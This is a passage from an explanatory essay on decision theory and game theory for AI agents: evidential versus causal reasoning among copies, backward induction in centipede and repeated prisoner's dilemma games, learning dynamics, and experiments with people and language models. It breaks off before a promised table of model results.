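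An example in the paper's appendix, adapted here to the prisoner's dilemma, shows how the coupling arises. Suppose Ann thinks it equally likely that she and Bob are both cooperative, each cooperating 90% of the time, or both uncooperative, each cooperating 10% of the time. In either case, their moves are independent. Before she chooses, she thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will cooperate. If she cooperates and treats this as evidence, the chance that they are both cooperative rises to 90%, and the chance that Bob cooperates rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If she defects, the chance that Bob cooperates falls to 18%. Cooperating is then worth 2.46 and defecting 1.72. A causal agent would keep the estimate at 50% whichever move it considered, so it would value cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3.

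The correlation exists only because Ann doesn't know what kind of agent she is. If she already knew that they were both cooperative, she would expect Bob to cooperate 90% of the time whatever she did. Defecting would then be worth 4.6 and cooperating 2.7. So self-knowledge can remove the evidence that made cooperation attractive.

Meulemans and colleagues expect similarity between agents to be common, because agents may share an origin, such as the same base model, or independently reach the same solution to a problem. They choose the evidential rule because it makes possible some cooperation that the causal rule prevents, and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The first reason will not persuade a causal theorist, who can agree that evidential agents do better together and still deny that they choose rationally.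 The second concerns how models make predictions, and doesn't show that they choose their actions this way. Meulemans and colleagues set functional decision theory aside because they consider it hard to formalize for sequential decisions and far removed from current prediction models.

Coupled beliefs can also improve prediction, because an agent can use its model of itself to anticipate a similar agent in a new situation. The paper proves that a coupled prior predicts at least as well, on average, as the same prior with the coupling removed. But the average is weighted by the agent's own prior, so the benefit depends on real agents being about as similar as the agent assumed.

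### How likely a copy has to be

In the paper's main example, two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent initially assigns probability α to its opponent being an exact copy of itself, and the remaining probability to the opponent's policy being an independent draw from a pool of deterministic policies. The agents are in fact identical, so they make the same move in every round, but they don't know in advance that they will.

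Let *m* be the chance that a policy drawn from the pool would have produced the moves seen so far. A copy would certainly have matched the agent's moves, and an independent opponent would have matched them with probability *m*. The odds that the opponent is a copy are therefore α to (1 − α)*m*. Cooperating gains the agent 1 point if the opponent is a copy, because the agent gets 2 instead of 1. It loses the agent 1 point if the opponent is independent, whatever that opponent does. The agent should therefore cooperate if α > (1 − α)*m*, or equivalently if α > *m*/(1 + *m*).

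| Chance *m* that an independent opponent would have matched so far | Prior α above which the agent cooperates |
|---|---|
| 1 (before the first round) | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 |
| 0.25 | 1/5 |
| 0.1 | 1/11 |
| 0.01 | 1/101 |

With a prior of 20%, both agents defect at first. Each further match makes coincidence a less likely explanation, and once *m* falls below 0.25 they switch to cooperation permanently. However, *m* can't fall below the share of policies in the pool that would keep defecting against a defector. If that share is 0.25 or more, the two agents defect forever, because they never give enough weight to the possibility that they are copies.

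Meulemans and colleagues argue on grounds of simplicity for a high prior that the two agents are identical, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This prior may be reasonable for an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings, but an AI agent will often have better evidence, such as how often its operator pairs it with copies of itself.

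### Beliefs about the move an agent rejects

Once the agents in this example have cooperated long enough, each predicts its own cooperation almost perfectly. In the limit, Ann assigns probability zero to her own defection, and the rules of probability no longer determine what she should expect Bob to do if she defected. This is also why she could believe Bob's empty threat in the two-firm game.

The paper fills the gap with what it calls a conditional completion. It takes a sequence of models that leave every action possible and converge to the agent's actual model. The agent's belief about what would follow a rejected action is the limit of these models' predictions given that action. Suppose each model gives mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and mutual defection ε, with ε shrinking towards zero. However small ε is, Ann's defection implies Bob's. In the limit she expects 2 from cooperating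 and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates.

A different sequence can give the opposite answer. If it assigns the small probability ε to the outcome in which Ann alone defects, she expects Bob to cooperate even if she defects, and defecting appears to be worth 3. Both sequences approach the same prediction, that both players cooperate, so Ann can't learn which completion is right from observing cooperation, however much of it she sees. Cooperation is a best reply as long as she thinks Bob would be no more than 50% likely to cooperate if she defected.

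A subjective embedded equilibrium is a set of policies and predictive models in which each policy is a best reply to its agent's model, completed in this way, and each model is correct about the play that actually occurs. The models can be wrong about rejected actions, as a follow-up paper, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), also notes. The stricter "embedded equilibrium" requires all players to fill the gaps in their models with one commonly known distribution.

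Meulemans and colleagues prove that if agents also have to learn their payoffs, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. An agent might wrongly believe that changing its behaviour would be disastrous, and so never try it and find out. The same is true of the corresponding concept for conventional agents, so the evidential rule is not the cause. Ann and Bob know their payoffs, so they can hold fewer mistaken beliefs of this kind.

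The convergence theorem for repeated games applies to agents that know their own payoffs, see every move, and play forever. Each agent's prior must give nonzero probability to every history and to the true universe, which includes the agent itself. Under these conditions, the agents' play eventually gets arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer had shown a similar result for conventional agents and Nash equilibrium.

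This leaves most questions about finite games open. The agents may not converge until after round 10. The last round of a game also happens only once, and earlier rounds can't show the agents how an opponent behaves when no more rounds follow. Even after the agents converge, the equilibrium may be mutual defection.

### Planning a fixed number of steps ahead

Some of the agents in the paper plan a limited number of moves ahead and use a self-model to predict their later moves. A one-step planner compares its available moves, assuming it will then act as its self-model predicts. A *k*-step planner works out the best choices for its next *k* moves and uses the self-model after that. As the self-model learns to predict *k*-step planning, each decision comes to take account of about 2*k* steps, and later of more.

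For every fixed *k*, the paper constructs a case in which a *k*-step planner with a prior favouring simple universes never comes to plan without limit, even though its hypotheses include the truth. An agent that keeps increasing *k* avoids this problem.

Planning depth can change what an agent does in the centipede game. In the earlier example, where Ann wrongly forecast that she would pass at move 3, a one-step planner would rely on that forecast and take at move 1. A two-step planner would work out that it would take at move 3, so it would pass at move 1. Ann has only two moves in this game, so a two-step planner doesn't need the self-model. In a longer game, a *k*-step planner could still take at move 1 because of a wrong forecast about a move beyond its *k*th.

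### Simultaneous last rounds and sequential last moves

No published work appears to compare the three rules in the two finite games used here, so this comparison is a new application of the rules. It assumes that the agents are exact copies of each other and know it.

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, causal agents defect in round 10, and backward induction then leads them to defect in every earlier round. Evidential agents cooperate in round 10, because each treats its own choice as evidence of the other's simultaneous choice. Without defection in round 10, the backward argument has nothing to start from. In round 9, evidential agents expect 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, with 3 to follow in round 10 either way, so they cooperate again. The same comparison holds in every earlier round, so each player gets 30 in total.

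If Ann isn't sure that Bob is a copy, and thinks any other opponent would defect in round 10, her expected payoff in that round is three times the chance that he is a copy if she cooperates, and 1 if she defects. So she should cooperate if that chance is above one third. Nine rounds of matching moves raise the chance if other opponents would sometimes have moved differently, but they are no evidence against a mimic that cooperates for nine rounds in order to defect in the tenth. The pool in the earlier example contained no mimics.

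Randomness also weakens the evidence. If both copies cooperate with a known probability and draw their moves independently, Ann learns nothing about Bob's move from her own.

Now suppose Ann and Bob play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, but Bob sees Ann's move before choosing his own. If she has cooperated, he gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. He already knows her move, so his choice can't be evidence about it, and an evidential Bob defects. He also defects if she has defected. Ann predicts this and defects, so each gets 1. The players are still copies and the payoffs are the same, so the order of moves alone has ended their cooperation.

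The centipede game has this sequential form throughout. When Bob reaches move 4, he knows that Ann has passed twice, and she has no moves left. His choice is not evidence about anything else that affects his payoff, so he takes 6 over 5 whether he reasons evidentially or causally.

At move 3, Ann's choice could still be evidence about Bob's. But she would be wrong to infer from her own pass that their shared program tends to pass, because the program takes at move 4. If she made this mistake, she might think Bob was more than one third likely to pass at move 4, and passing would then seem worth more than the 4 she gets by taking. An Ann who predicts the program accurately takes at move 3. The same reasoning leads Bob to take at move 2 and Ann to take at move 1. Accurate prediction therefore restores the unravelling, and the players end up with (2,1).

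### One policy for both roles

A policy-level agent can avoid this outcome. Suppose the program chooses its policy before it knows whether it will play as Ann or as Bob, and considers the two roles equally likely. Its copy will follow the same policy in the other role, so each policy's expected payoff is the average of the two players' payoffs under that policy.

| Where the shared policy first takes | Ann, Bob | Average |
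|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 2, 1 | 1.5 |
| Move 2 | 1, 4 | 2.5 |
| Move 3 | 4, 3 | 3.5 |
| Move 4 | 3, 6 | 4.5 |
| Never | 6, 5 | 5.5 |

The program's best policy is to pass throughout. Taking at move 4 would gain it 1 point when it plays as Bob but lose it 3 points when it plays as Ann.

Bob doesn't need to be uncertain about his role if Ann can predict him. Suppose he knows that he is Bob, and that Ann will have worked out his choice at move 4 before she moves at move 3. If his procedure takes at move 4, she takes at move 3 and he gets 3. If it passes, she passes and he gets 5. If it takes at move 2, he gets 4. So the best of these three procedures for Bob is the one that passes at both moves.

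The next table gives the outcomes when both copies use the same rule.

| Game | Causal | Evidential | Policy-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, one simultaneous round | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Bob sees Ann's move | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, ten simultaneous rounds | 10, 10 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| Four-move centipede game | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 6, 5 |

### The causal theorist's objections

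Causal theorists object to cooperating with a copy mainly because Bob's move doesn't depend causally on Ann's, so whichever move he makes, she gets more by defecting. An evidential Ann seems to give up a larger payoff to make the move that would be good news about Bob.

Her defenders reply that this argument gives weight to outcomes that can't happen. If Bob is an exact copy, Ann will never find that she has defected while he has cooperated. The causal theorist accepts this as a prediction, but denies that it shows what would have happened if Ann had chosen differently. Spohn and Radzvilas write in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* that game theorists have usually taken causal independence to imply that players see their choices as evidentially independent too. That inference clearly fails for copies, whose choices are evidence about each other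 even when neither affects the other.

Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) defines an equilibrium in which the players' moves can be correlated. A joint probability distribution over the moves is a dependency equilibrium if every move with positive probability has an expected payoff, conditional on the player making it, at least as high as that of any other move the player could make. Probabilities conditional on a move that has probability zero are undefined, so the paper uses limits to define them. Meulemans and colleagues later adapted that approach.

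With the same payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, suppose mutual cooperation and mutual defection each have probability 3/8, and each of the two mismatches has probability 1/8. If Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 3/4, so she expects 1.5. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 1/4, and she again expects 1.5. Both moves are equally good, so this is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual cooperation with probability 1 is also a dependency equilibrium, and no other is better for either player. The concept doesn't require cooperation, though, because mutual defection with probability 1 is a dependency equilibrium too.

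Spohn admits that these equilibria look like "causal nonsense", since Ann's choice seems to depend on Bob's and his on hers. He replies that two events can be correlated because they have a common cause. Players can believe that something in their shared background produced both of their decision situations, without believing that their choices cause each other. For two copies of an agent, the obvious common cause is the program they both run.

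This explains the correlation. On Spohn's account, the players are free to break the connection between their decisions and defect, or to maintain it and cooperate. But a causal theorist will still say that Ann should break it, because Bob's move is the same either way. The 2007 paper only sketches the larger theory that Spohn's answer relies on, in which the agent's own decision situation is part of the model.

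Spohn also criticises a simpler argument for cooperation, the "mirror principle", which holds that players in the same situation act alike. Mutual defection satisfies this principle too, so a theory of rationality must explain why the players choose cooperation. It is also unclear how to apply the principle when the players' situations differ, as Ann's and Bob's do in the centipede game.

Spohn accepts that backward induction is valid under appropriate conditions, but finds its conclusion about the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma so implausible that it amounts to an "outright refutation of the underlying theory of rationality". He therefore revises the theory of the one-shot game, where the backward argument starts. He had earlier tried to avoid this conclusion through the repeated game itself, in *A Rationalization of Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, but later withdrew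 that attempt.

Dependency equilibria apply to games in which each player chooses a whole strategy once. Spohn proves that a definite pair of strategies is a dependency equilibrium if both players do at least as well as in some Nash equilibrium. In the four-move game, the outcomes (2,1), (4,3), (3,6) and (6,5) meet this condition, and they are the same four that identical programs can support. But if Bob chooses again at move 4, he takes, which rules out (6,5).

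The causal objection is stronger against policy-level rules. At move 4, Bob knows his role, Ann has passed twice, and he gets 1 point less by passing than by taking. Nothing he does now can change her decisions. The usual reply is that if Bob's procedure would take at move 4, he seldom gets there, because Ann predicts this and stops the game first. The causal theorist answers that this gives Bob a reason to bind himself before the game, perhaps with a deposit, but no reason to pass if he reaches move 4 without having done so.

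Even on the policy-level view, passing makes sense only if Ann's forecast depends on what Bob's procedure would do. Suppose she predicts his choice at move 4 correctly with probability *a*, and at move 3 she passes if she expects him to pass and takes otherwise. Once the game reaches move 3, a procedure that passes at move 4 earns Bob an average of 5*a* + 3(1 − *a*) = 3 + 2*a*, while one that takes there earns him 3*a* + 6(1 − *a*) = 6 − 3*a*. Passing is therefore the better policy if Ann is right more than 60% of the time. A copy of Bob that can run the move-4 decision in advance would easily exceed that threshold. If Ann only guesses from Bob's reputation, and his procedure has no influence on her guess, even a policy-level Bob should take at move 4.

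## What trained agents learn about positions they never reach

A program that has the whole game tree can solve the four-move game before playing it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that backward induction with perfect information is dynamic programming, a standard method of solving problems by working back from their final states. Most trained agents learn differently. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries moves and gradually favours those that brought more reward. If Ann learns to take at move 1, both agents stop getting evidence about moves 2, 3 and 4.

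### Beliefs that experience never corrects

Suppose Bob would pass at both of his moves, but Ann believes he would take at move 2. She takes at move 1 in every game and gets 2, when she could have had 6. She never tests this belief, just as she never tests her forecasts of her own later moves.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, defined by Fudenberg and Levine (1993) in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best reply to that player's beliefs about the others. These beliefs are correct about the positions that play reaches but can be wrong about all other positions. Fudenberg and Levine think of this equilibrium as the end point of learning for players who see only the moves their opponents actually make. Beliefs can stay wrong in this way only if the game has successive moves. If players move only once, simultaneously, and see the result, Fudenberg and Kamada expect settled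 play to be a Nash equilibrium.

In *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, Kalai and Lehrer study a similar concept for games that repeat forever. In a subjective equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to that player's own beliefs, and those beliefs give every course of play the same probability as the real strategies do. Further evidence can then only reinforce the beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer show that if players observe all moves, their behaviour approximates that of a Nash equilibrium. Ann's mistake shows why a false belief can lead to a Nash outcome. If Bob really had the strategy she fears, the moves would be the same and her choice would be correct.

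With three players, wrong beliefs about a position that is never reached can sustain an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) discusses a game in which either of two players can end the status quo, after which a third chooses left or right without knowing which of them ended it. The first player would gain from ending it if the third chose left, and the second would gain if the third chose right. If the first expects right and the second expects left, both leave the status quo alone. At least one of them is wrong, but neither finds out because the third never has to choose.

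### What untested beliefs can support in the four-move game

If Ann and Bob know their own payoffs, untested beliefs can support only one outcome of the four-move game, in which Ann takes at move 1. Bob takes at move 4 whenever play gets there, because taking gives him 6 and passing gives him 5, so he doesn't need to predict anything. If Ann regularly passed at move 3, she would see him do this and start taking at move 3 instead. If Bob regularly passed at move 2, he would then see Ann take at move 3 and start taking at move 2. Ann would then learn to take at move 1.

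This follows the steps of Aumann's 1998 proof, but observation replaces common knowledge, so neither player has to know that the other is rational.

If Ann and Bob have to learn their payoffs by trying moves, false estimates can keep them at any of the five outcomes, much as in the result of Meulemans and colleagues.

| Outcome | What upsets it if players know their payoffs | False estimate that can preserve it if they don't |
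|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | Nothing | None needed |
| 1, 4 | Ann sees Bob take at move 2 | Ann values taking at move 1 below 1 |
| 4, 3 | Bob sees Ann take at move 3 | Bob values taking at move 2 below 3 |
| 3, 6 | Ann sees Bob take at move 4 | Ann values taking at move 3 below 3 |
| 6, 5 | Bob prefers 6 to 5 at move 4 | Bob values taking at move 4 below 5 |

*Subjective games and equilibria* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1995) covers players who lack objective knowledge of the game itself. One of its examples is the bandit problem, in which a player chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts and may give up on the best one after a few unlucky tries.

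A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward from each move in each situation, and usually chooses the move with the highest estimate. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, two Q-learners that never explore can go from constant defection to steady cooperation. Once they are cooperating, they update only their estimates for cooperating. Their estimates for defecting stay at their old, lower values, so their policies never change again.

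Agents can also combine experience with deduction. Dekel and colleagues propose a stricter equilibrium in which players assume that opponents will maximise their known payoffs. They drop this assumption about an opponent who has departed from expected play, since that opponent's payoffs may not be what they seemed. In the one-town chain-store game, this equilibrium rules out the store's threat, because the competitor expects the store to accommodate even if nobody has ever entered. In the four-move game, the equilibrium doesn't determine Bob's choice at move 2, because Ann has departed from expected play if she passes, and Bob may believe that she would pass again.

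### How training can unravel the game

Suppose that, at the start of training, both agents choose between taking and passing at random with equal probability.

| Move | Share of games that reach it | Average reward from taking | Average reward from passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ann) | 100% | 2 | 2.63 |
| 2 (Bob) | 50% | 4 | 4.25 |
| 3 (Ann) | 25% | 4 | 4.5 |
| 4 (Bob) | 12.5% | 6 | 5 |

At first, passing earns more than taking at every move except move 4. Both agents therefore learn to pass at the earlier moves, so play reaches move 4 more often and Bob learns to take there. Once he passes at move 4 less than a third of the time, Ann earns more by taking at move 3. Once she passes there less than about a third of the time, Bob earns more by taking at move 2, and Ann then learns to take at move 1. The agents thus learn from rewards alone to take at each move, in the same order as backward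 induction, from last to first.

Agents can get enough data to learn backward induction one move at a time, from the last move to the first, because play still reaches each move when they learn it. Data on later moves becomes scarce afterwards. If each agent still tries its rejected move 5% of the time, play reaches move 2 in one game in 20, move 3 in one in 400, and move 4 in one in 8,000. A neural network uses the same parameters at every position, so further training on move 1 could change what Bob would do at move 4, and he would have little chance to relearn his earlier choice.

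An agent can learn the wrong action for situations it rarely visits. In one simulation in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021), a Q-learner that should in theory have learned to always defect learned the grim strategy, because it had visited some situations too rarely for its estimates to become accurate.

Ann can also learn to take at move 1 by a shorter route. If both agents initially pass only 10% of the time, passing at move 1 earns her about 1.3 on average, and she soon stops passing. At first, play reaches move 4 in only one game in a thousand, so Bob may never learn what to do there. An observer who sees only that Ann takes immediately can't tell whether the agents have learned the whole backward solution or just its first move.

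Developers can avoid this ambiguity by training the last round first. *Temporal Induced Self-Play for Stochastic Bayesian Games* (2021) notes that in standard self-play, agents train by playing each other and learn only at the decision points they visit. Its method trains the agents on the last round, calculates what each situation in that round is worth, and then trains them on the round before. This turns one long game into a series of one-round games, but it requires a simulator that can start play from any position.

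Direct evidence from reinforcement learners in centipede games is scarce. *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (2024) includes a centipede environment, but merges each pair of turns into one simultaneous round, so Bob must choose before he knows whether Ann has passed. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium of this version, the first player still stops immediately.

### What slows or stops the unravelling

In the process just described, Bob first learns to take at move 4, which is easy because he is comparing two fixed rewards. The last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is harder to learn because both agents are still changing. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) simulates Q-learners that have no memory of past play. They cooperate much of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, even though defecting gives a higher reward against either move. Occasionally they switch to defection,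 but its estimated value drops almost immediately and they return to cooperation. This happens only when the benefit from mutual cooperation is large. If agents behaved this way in round 10, they would not settle on defection there, so backward induction would have no starting point.

Small samples can have a similar effect. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2020) studies agents that test each move *k* times, each time against a new opponent, and adopt the move with the higher average payoff. With one test of each move, an agent chooses cooperation only if it cooperated with a cooperator and defected against a defector. If 10% of the population cooperates, this happens 9% of the time, so cooperation dies out. With two tests of each move and a small enough gain from defecting, cooperation grows from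 10% to about 16%. For *k* above 1, the paper finds a stable state in which agents cooperate between 28% and 50% of the time.

Exploration usually helps unravelling, because it lets agents discover that taking gives them a higher payoff. But it can also correct a false belief that Ann holds about Bob. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that he always passes at move 2 and an 80% chance that he always takes. Passing once to test him lowers her expected payoff in that game by 0.4. If he passes, she can get 4 instead of 2 in every later game, so the 20% chance of this raises her expected payoff by 0.4 in each of those games. She should therefore test him if she expects at least two more games after this one.

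Bob can't test his belief about move 3 unless Ann passes first. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) calls false beliefs about unreached positions "superstitions". Patient players who experiment will correct superstitions about positions one step from the usual path, but those about positions two or more steps away can persist.

Agents that generalise too broadly can also misjudge positions they reach constantly. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020) considers centipede players who wrongly assume that an opponent is equally likely to stop at each turn. Suppose Ann makes this mistake, and Bob always passes at move 2 and takes at move 4. She sees him pass half the time, so at move 3 she expects an average of 4.5 from passing. She keeps passing and gets 3, when taking would give her 4. The game can settle at (3,6), an outcome that players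 who know their payoffs could not sustain through mistaken beliefs about positions they never reach. A neural network that treats similar positions alike could make the same mistake, but an agent that tracked its rewards at move 3 separately would correct it.

Discounting doesn't stop the backward argument, because the last round counts in full once an agent reaches it, as in the example from Mailath and colleagues. Hiding the end is more effective. An agent that knows only the previous round's result has to respond to a given result the same way in round 100 as in round 50, so it can't learn to defect only at the end. *AI4GCC* (2023), on training agents in simulated climate negotiations, suggests drawing each game's length at random so that agents can't anticipate the last round.

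### Cooperation learned from varied opponents

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026). Each player got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. They meant the game to stand in for an endless one, and considered 100 rounds long enough for the small networks they used.

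Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy was defined by five randomly drawn probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents had to infer what kind of opponent they faced from its moves.

The experiments tested two learning methods. A2C adjusts an agent's policy directly in response to rewards. Predictive policy improvement trains a model to predict the agent's own moves as well as its observations and rewards. The agent then uses this model to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours moves that lead to higher simulated rewards.

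| Training condition | Result between learning agents, for both methods |
|---|---|
| Mixed opponents, not identified | Cooperation |
| Mixed opponents, identified at the start | Mutual defection |
| Only another learning agent | Mutual defection |

These results come from ten training runs with different random starting conditions. Weis and colleagues explain them with further experiments. Agents trained against the varied fixed strategies learned to identify an opponent during a game and adapt to it. This made them vulnerable to extortion, in which an opponent rewards cooperation just enough to keep it going while taking the larger share. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of such a learner learned to extort it. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. With A2C this last step was unstable, and some pairs later fell back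 into mutual defection.

In the four-move game, a mix of opponents can support cooperation for a simpler reason, the reputation effect described earlier. Suppose half of all Bobs choose at random, the rest maximise their payoffs, and Ann can't tell them apart. In equilibrium, a maximising Bob passes at move 2 a quarter of the time, so the overall chance that Bob passes is 37.5%. Passing at move 1 is then worth 2.125 to Ann, and she passes. If she could identify the maximising Bobs, she would take immediately against them. Identifying opponents and removing the random ones would end cooperation here, as they did in the experiment.

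The experiment doesn't settle whether agents would unravel a game with a known end. The paper gives no defection rate for the rounds near 100, and a pair that defected only in round 100 would still have cooperated 99% of the time. The reward for learning to defect in that round is also small, because an agent that did so alone would raise its total only from 100 to 101. The agents' inputs didn't include the round number. A network with memory could learn to count, but the 15-round simulations wouldn't reach the end until about round 85. Larger networks, longer training or a visible round counter might produce a different result.

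The paper's theory doesn't rule out false beliefs about untried moves either. The paper proves that if the agents' models predict actual play perfectly, the result is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. The proof fills in an agent's beliefs about untried moves by supposing that it expects the lowest possible reward forever after any move it never makes.

### Whether proofs about learning reach finite games

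*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proves that players of an infinitely repeated game eventually predict future play accurately if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and their initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use. If they also choose best replies to their beliefs, their play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extends this result to agents that choose partly at random, as language models do. A "reasonably reasoning" agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and its choices eventually become almost optimal given those beliefs. In Kang's main example, the agent samples one guess about its opponent's strategy from its beliefs and plays a best reply to it. The randomness stops mattering if the evidence eventually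 rules out every wrong guess that would affect the agent's choice.

These theorems, like the convergence theorem of Meulemans and colleagues, concern endless play, so they don't cover finite games. A ten-round game could be over before the agents have learned enough. An agent that plays thousands of ten-round games would gather plenty of evidence about round 10, but the theorems would apply only if the whole series were treated as a single endless game and the agents cared about their rewards in later games too.

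The theorems also don't cover how agents would play at positions they don't reach. As Kang explains, John Nachbar showed that players can't in general both learn to predict their opponents and choose best replies after every possible history. Thomas Norman avoided this obstacle in 2022 by requiring accurate predictions only along the path that play takes, and Kang adopts the same restriction. Backward induction also requires accurate predictions off that path, because Ann's choice at move 1 depends on what would happen at moves she may never see.

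Kang's experiments with a language model also used games with no known last round. Each game had 200 guaranteed rounds, after which every round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents using Kang's procedure followed a suggested cooperative plan 99.5% of the time in rounds 190 to 200, after a prompt had told them to expect the same from their opponent. Agents that looked only one round ahead never followed the plan in those rounds. Kang describes a matched control with a fixed last round, which would test whether this cooperation depends on not knowing when the game will end, but the main results cover only the games with a random end.

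## How people and language models play when the end is known

A language model can read a game's rules in a prompt and start playing at once, much as people do in laboratory experiments, whereas some other agents learn a game by playing it thousands of times. Researchers have tested both people and language models in games with a known last move.

Backward reasoning in the centipede game begins at move 3, where Ann has to predict what Bob will do at move 4. Move 4 is the last move, so Bob only has to compare 6 with 5, and his choice doesn't test backward induction. If he passes, either he has misjudged the payoffs or he cares about something besides his own points.

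### People in centipede games

*An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) reported the first laboratory test of the game. According to EconPort, an economics teaching site, the first player took immediately in 7% of four-move games, 1% of six-move games and 15% of games with high payoffs. McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that the players might lack complete information about each other, as in the reputation models. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) found somewhat faster unravelling in a replication.

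Generosity could also explain these results, since each pass increases the total payoff. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* removed that motive by keeping the total the same at every move, so that a pass only shifted money between the players. People still often departed from the equilibrium.

Chess players are used to working backwards from a final position, so two teams of economists had them play the centipede game. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found in 2009 that 69% of highly ranked chess players took at the first move, and that every grandmaster did. Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found that top chess players almost never took at the first move. They also had their subjects play Race to 100, in which two players take turns adding a small number to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. Trust and generosity can't make both players better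 off in this game, so it tests backward reasoning more directly. Many of the chess players reasoned correctly in Race to 100, but this didn't predict how they played the centipede game.

A grandmaster who can solve the centipede game still has to guess whether the opponent will end it by taking the larger share. Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that students played close to the equilibrium when they faced chess players, which suggests that beliefs about the opponent mattered. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, objects that their experiment relied on common knowledge of rationality among chess players, which nobody can verify.

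### Measuring belief in the other player's rationality

Wang instead asked players what they believed. In 2013, 120 students at the University of Pittsburgh each played a three-move centipede game 15 times against changing partners. Half played a version in which the total payoff grew, and half a version in which it stayed constant. In both versions, the first player should pass if he believes the second is more than one third likely to pass, and the second should pass if he believes the first is more than two thirds likely to pass again.

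All players chose a move in advance for each of their positions. The first players also predicted what the second players had chosen. The second players gave probabilities for the first players' strategies and predictions, once before play began and again if the first player passed.

Players usually chose a best reply to their own beliefs, at a rate below 100% but not significantly below 80%. But even at the start, many didn't fully believe that their opponent was rational. The second players' initial confidence in their opponents rose towards 100% with experience when the total payoff was constant, but not when it grew.

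After seeing a pass, second players seldom remained certain that the first player was rational and believed them to be rational too. This directly tests strong belief in rationality, the condition Battigalli and Siniscalchi used to derive the backward-induction path, and the condition failed at the position where Bob needs it. Wang's explanation is that some players value a larger total for its own sake, and the others can't tell which players these are.

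### People in repeated dilemmas

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) analysed earlier experiments and a new one of their own on repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a known last round. They found that people often come to cooperate until some chosen round, as long as the other player does, and then defect. With experience, the first defection moves to earlier rounds. People therefore seem to learn the backward argument gradually, from the end of the game, instead of working it all out before they start.

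People don't completely learn to defect in the last round. Their cooperation in that round usually settles at between 10% and 20%, according to Affonso (2026), who uses this range as a benchmark for language models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.

### Known and unknown last rounds

*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a known end and an open one. The models played against each other and against themselves. The prompt said that the game would last exactly ten rounds in one condition and at least ten in the other.

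With "at least ten" rounds, every model cooperated in every round. With "exactly ten", Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated throughout, while GPT-5 defected in round 10 of every game but never earlier.

Doubt about the opponent can't explain cooperation in round 10, because defecting in that round scores more whatever the opponent does. But doubt could explain why GPT-5 didn't defect until then. If GPT-5 expected the others to cooperate to the end, it was right about four of its five opponents. With the standard payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, it would have scored 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 against each of them, the most any player can score against tit-for-tat. Against itself it would have scored 28, two points fewer than if both copies had cooperated throughout.

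The four models that cooperated in round 10 may have overlooked its significance or preferred to cooperate. Another experiment in the paper, which didn't state the number of rounds, gives some evidence about their goals. The basic prompt told the models that their final reward was their total number of points. When the researchers added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to almost always defecting. So telling these models that their reward was their total points was not enough to make them focus only on maximizing it.

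The added sentence didn't make the models better at calculating, though. Constant defection against tit-for-tat earns only 14 points in ten rounds, less than half of what steady cooperation earns. The models may have associated the wording with competitive play without working out which strategy would earn the most points.

### Three patterns in the last round

Affonso tested 25 models in repeated cooperation games. The prompts stated the total number of rounds and the current round, and the models produced 7,668 ten-round sequences. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

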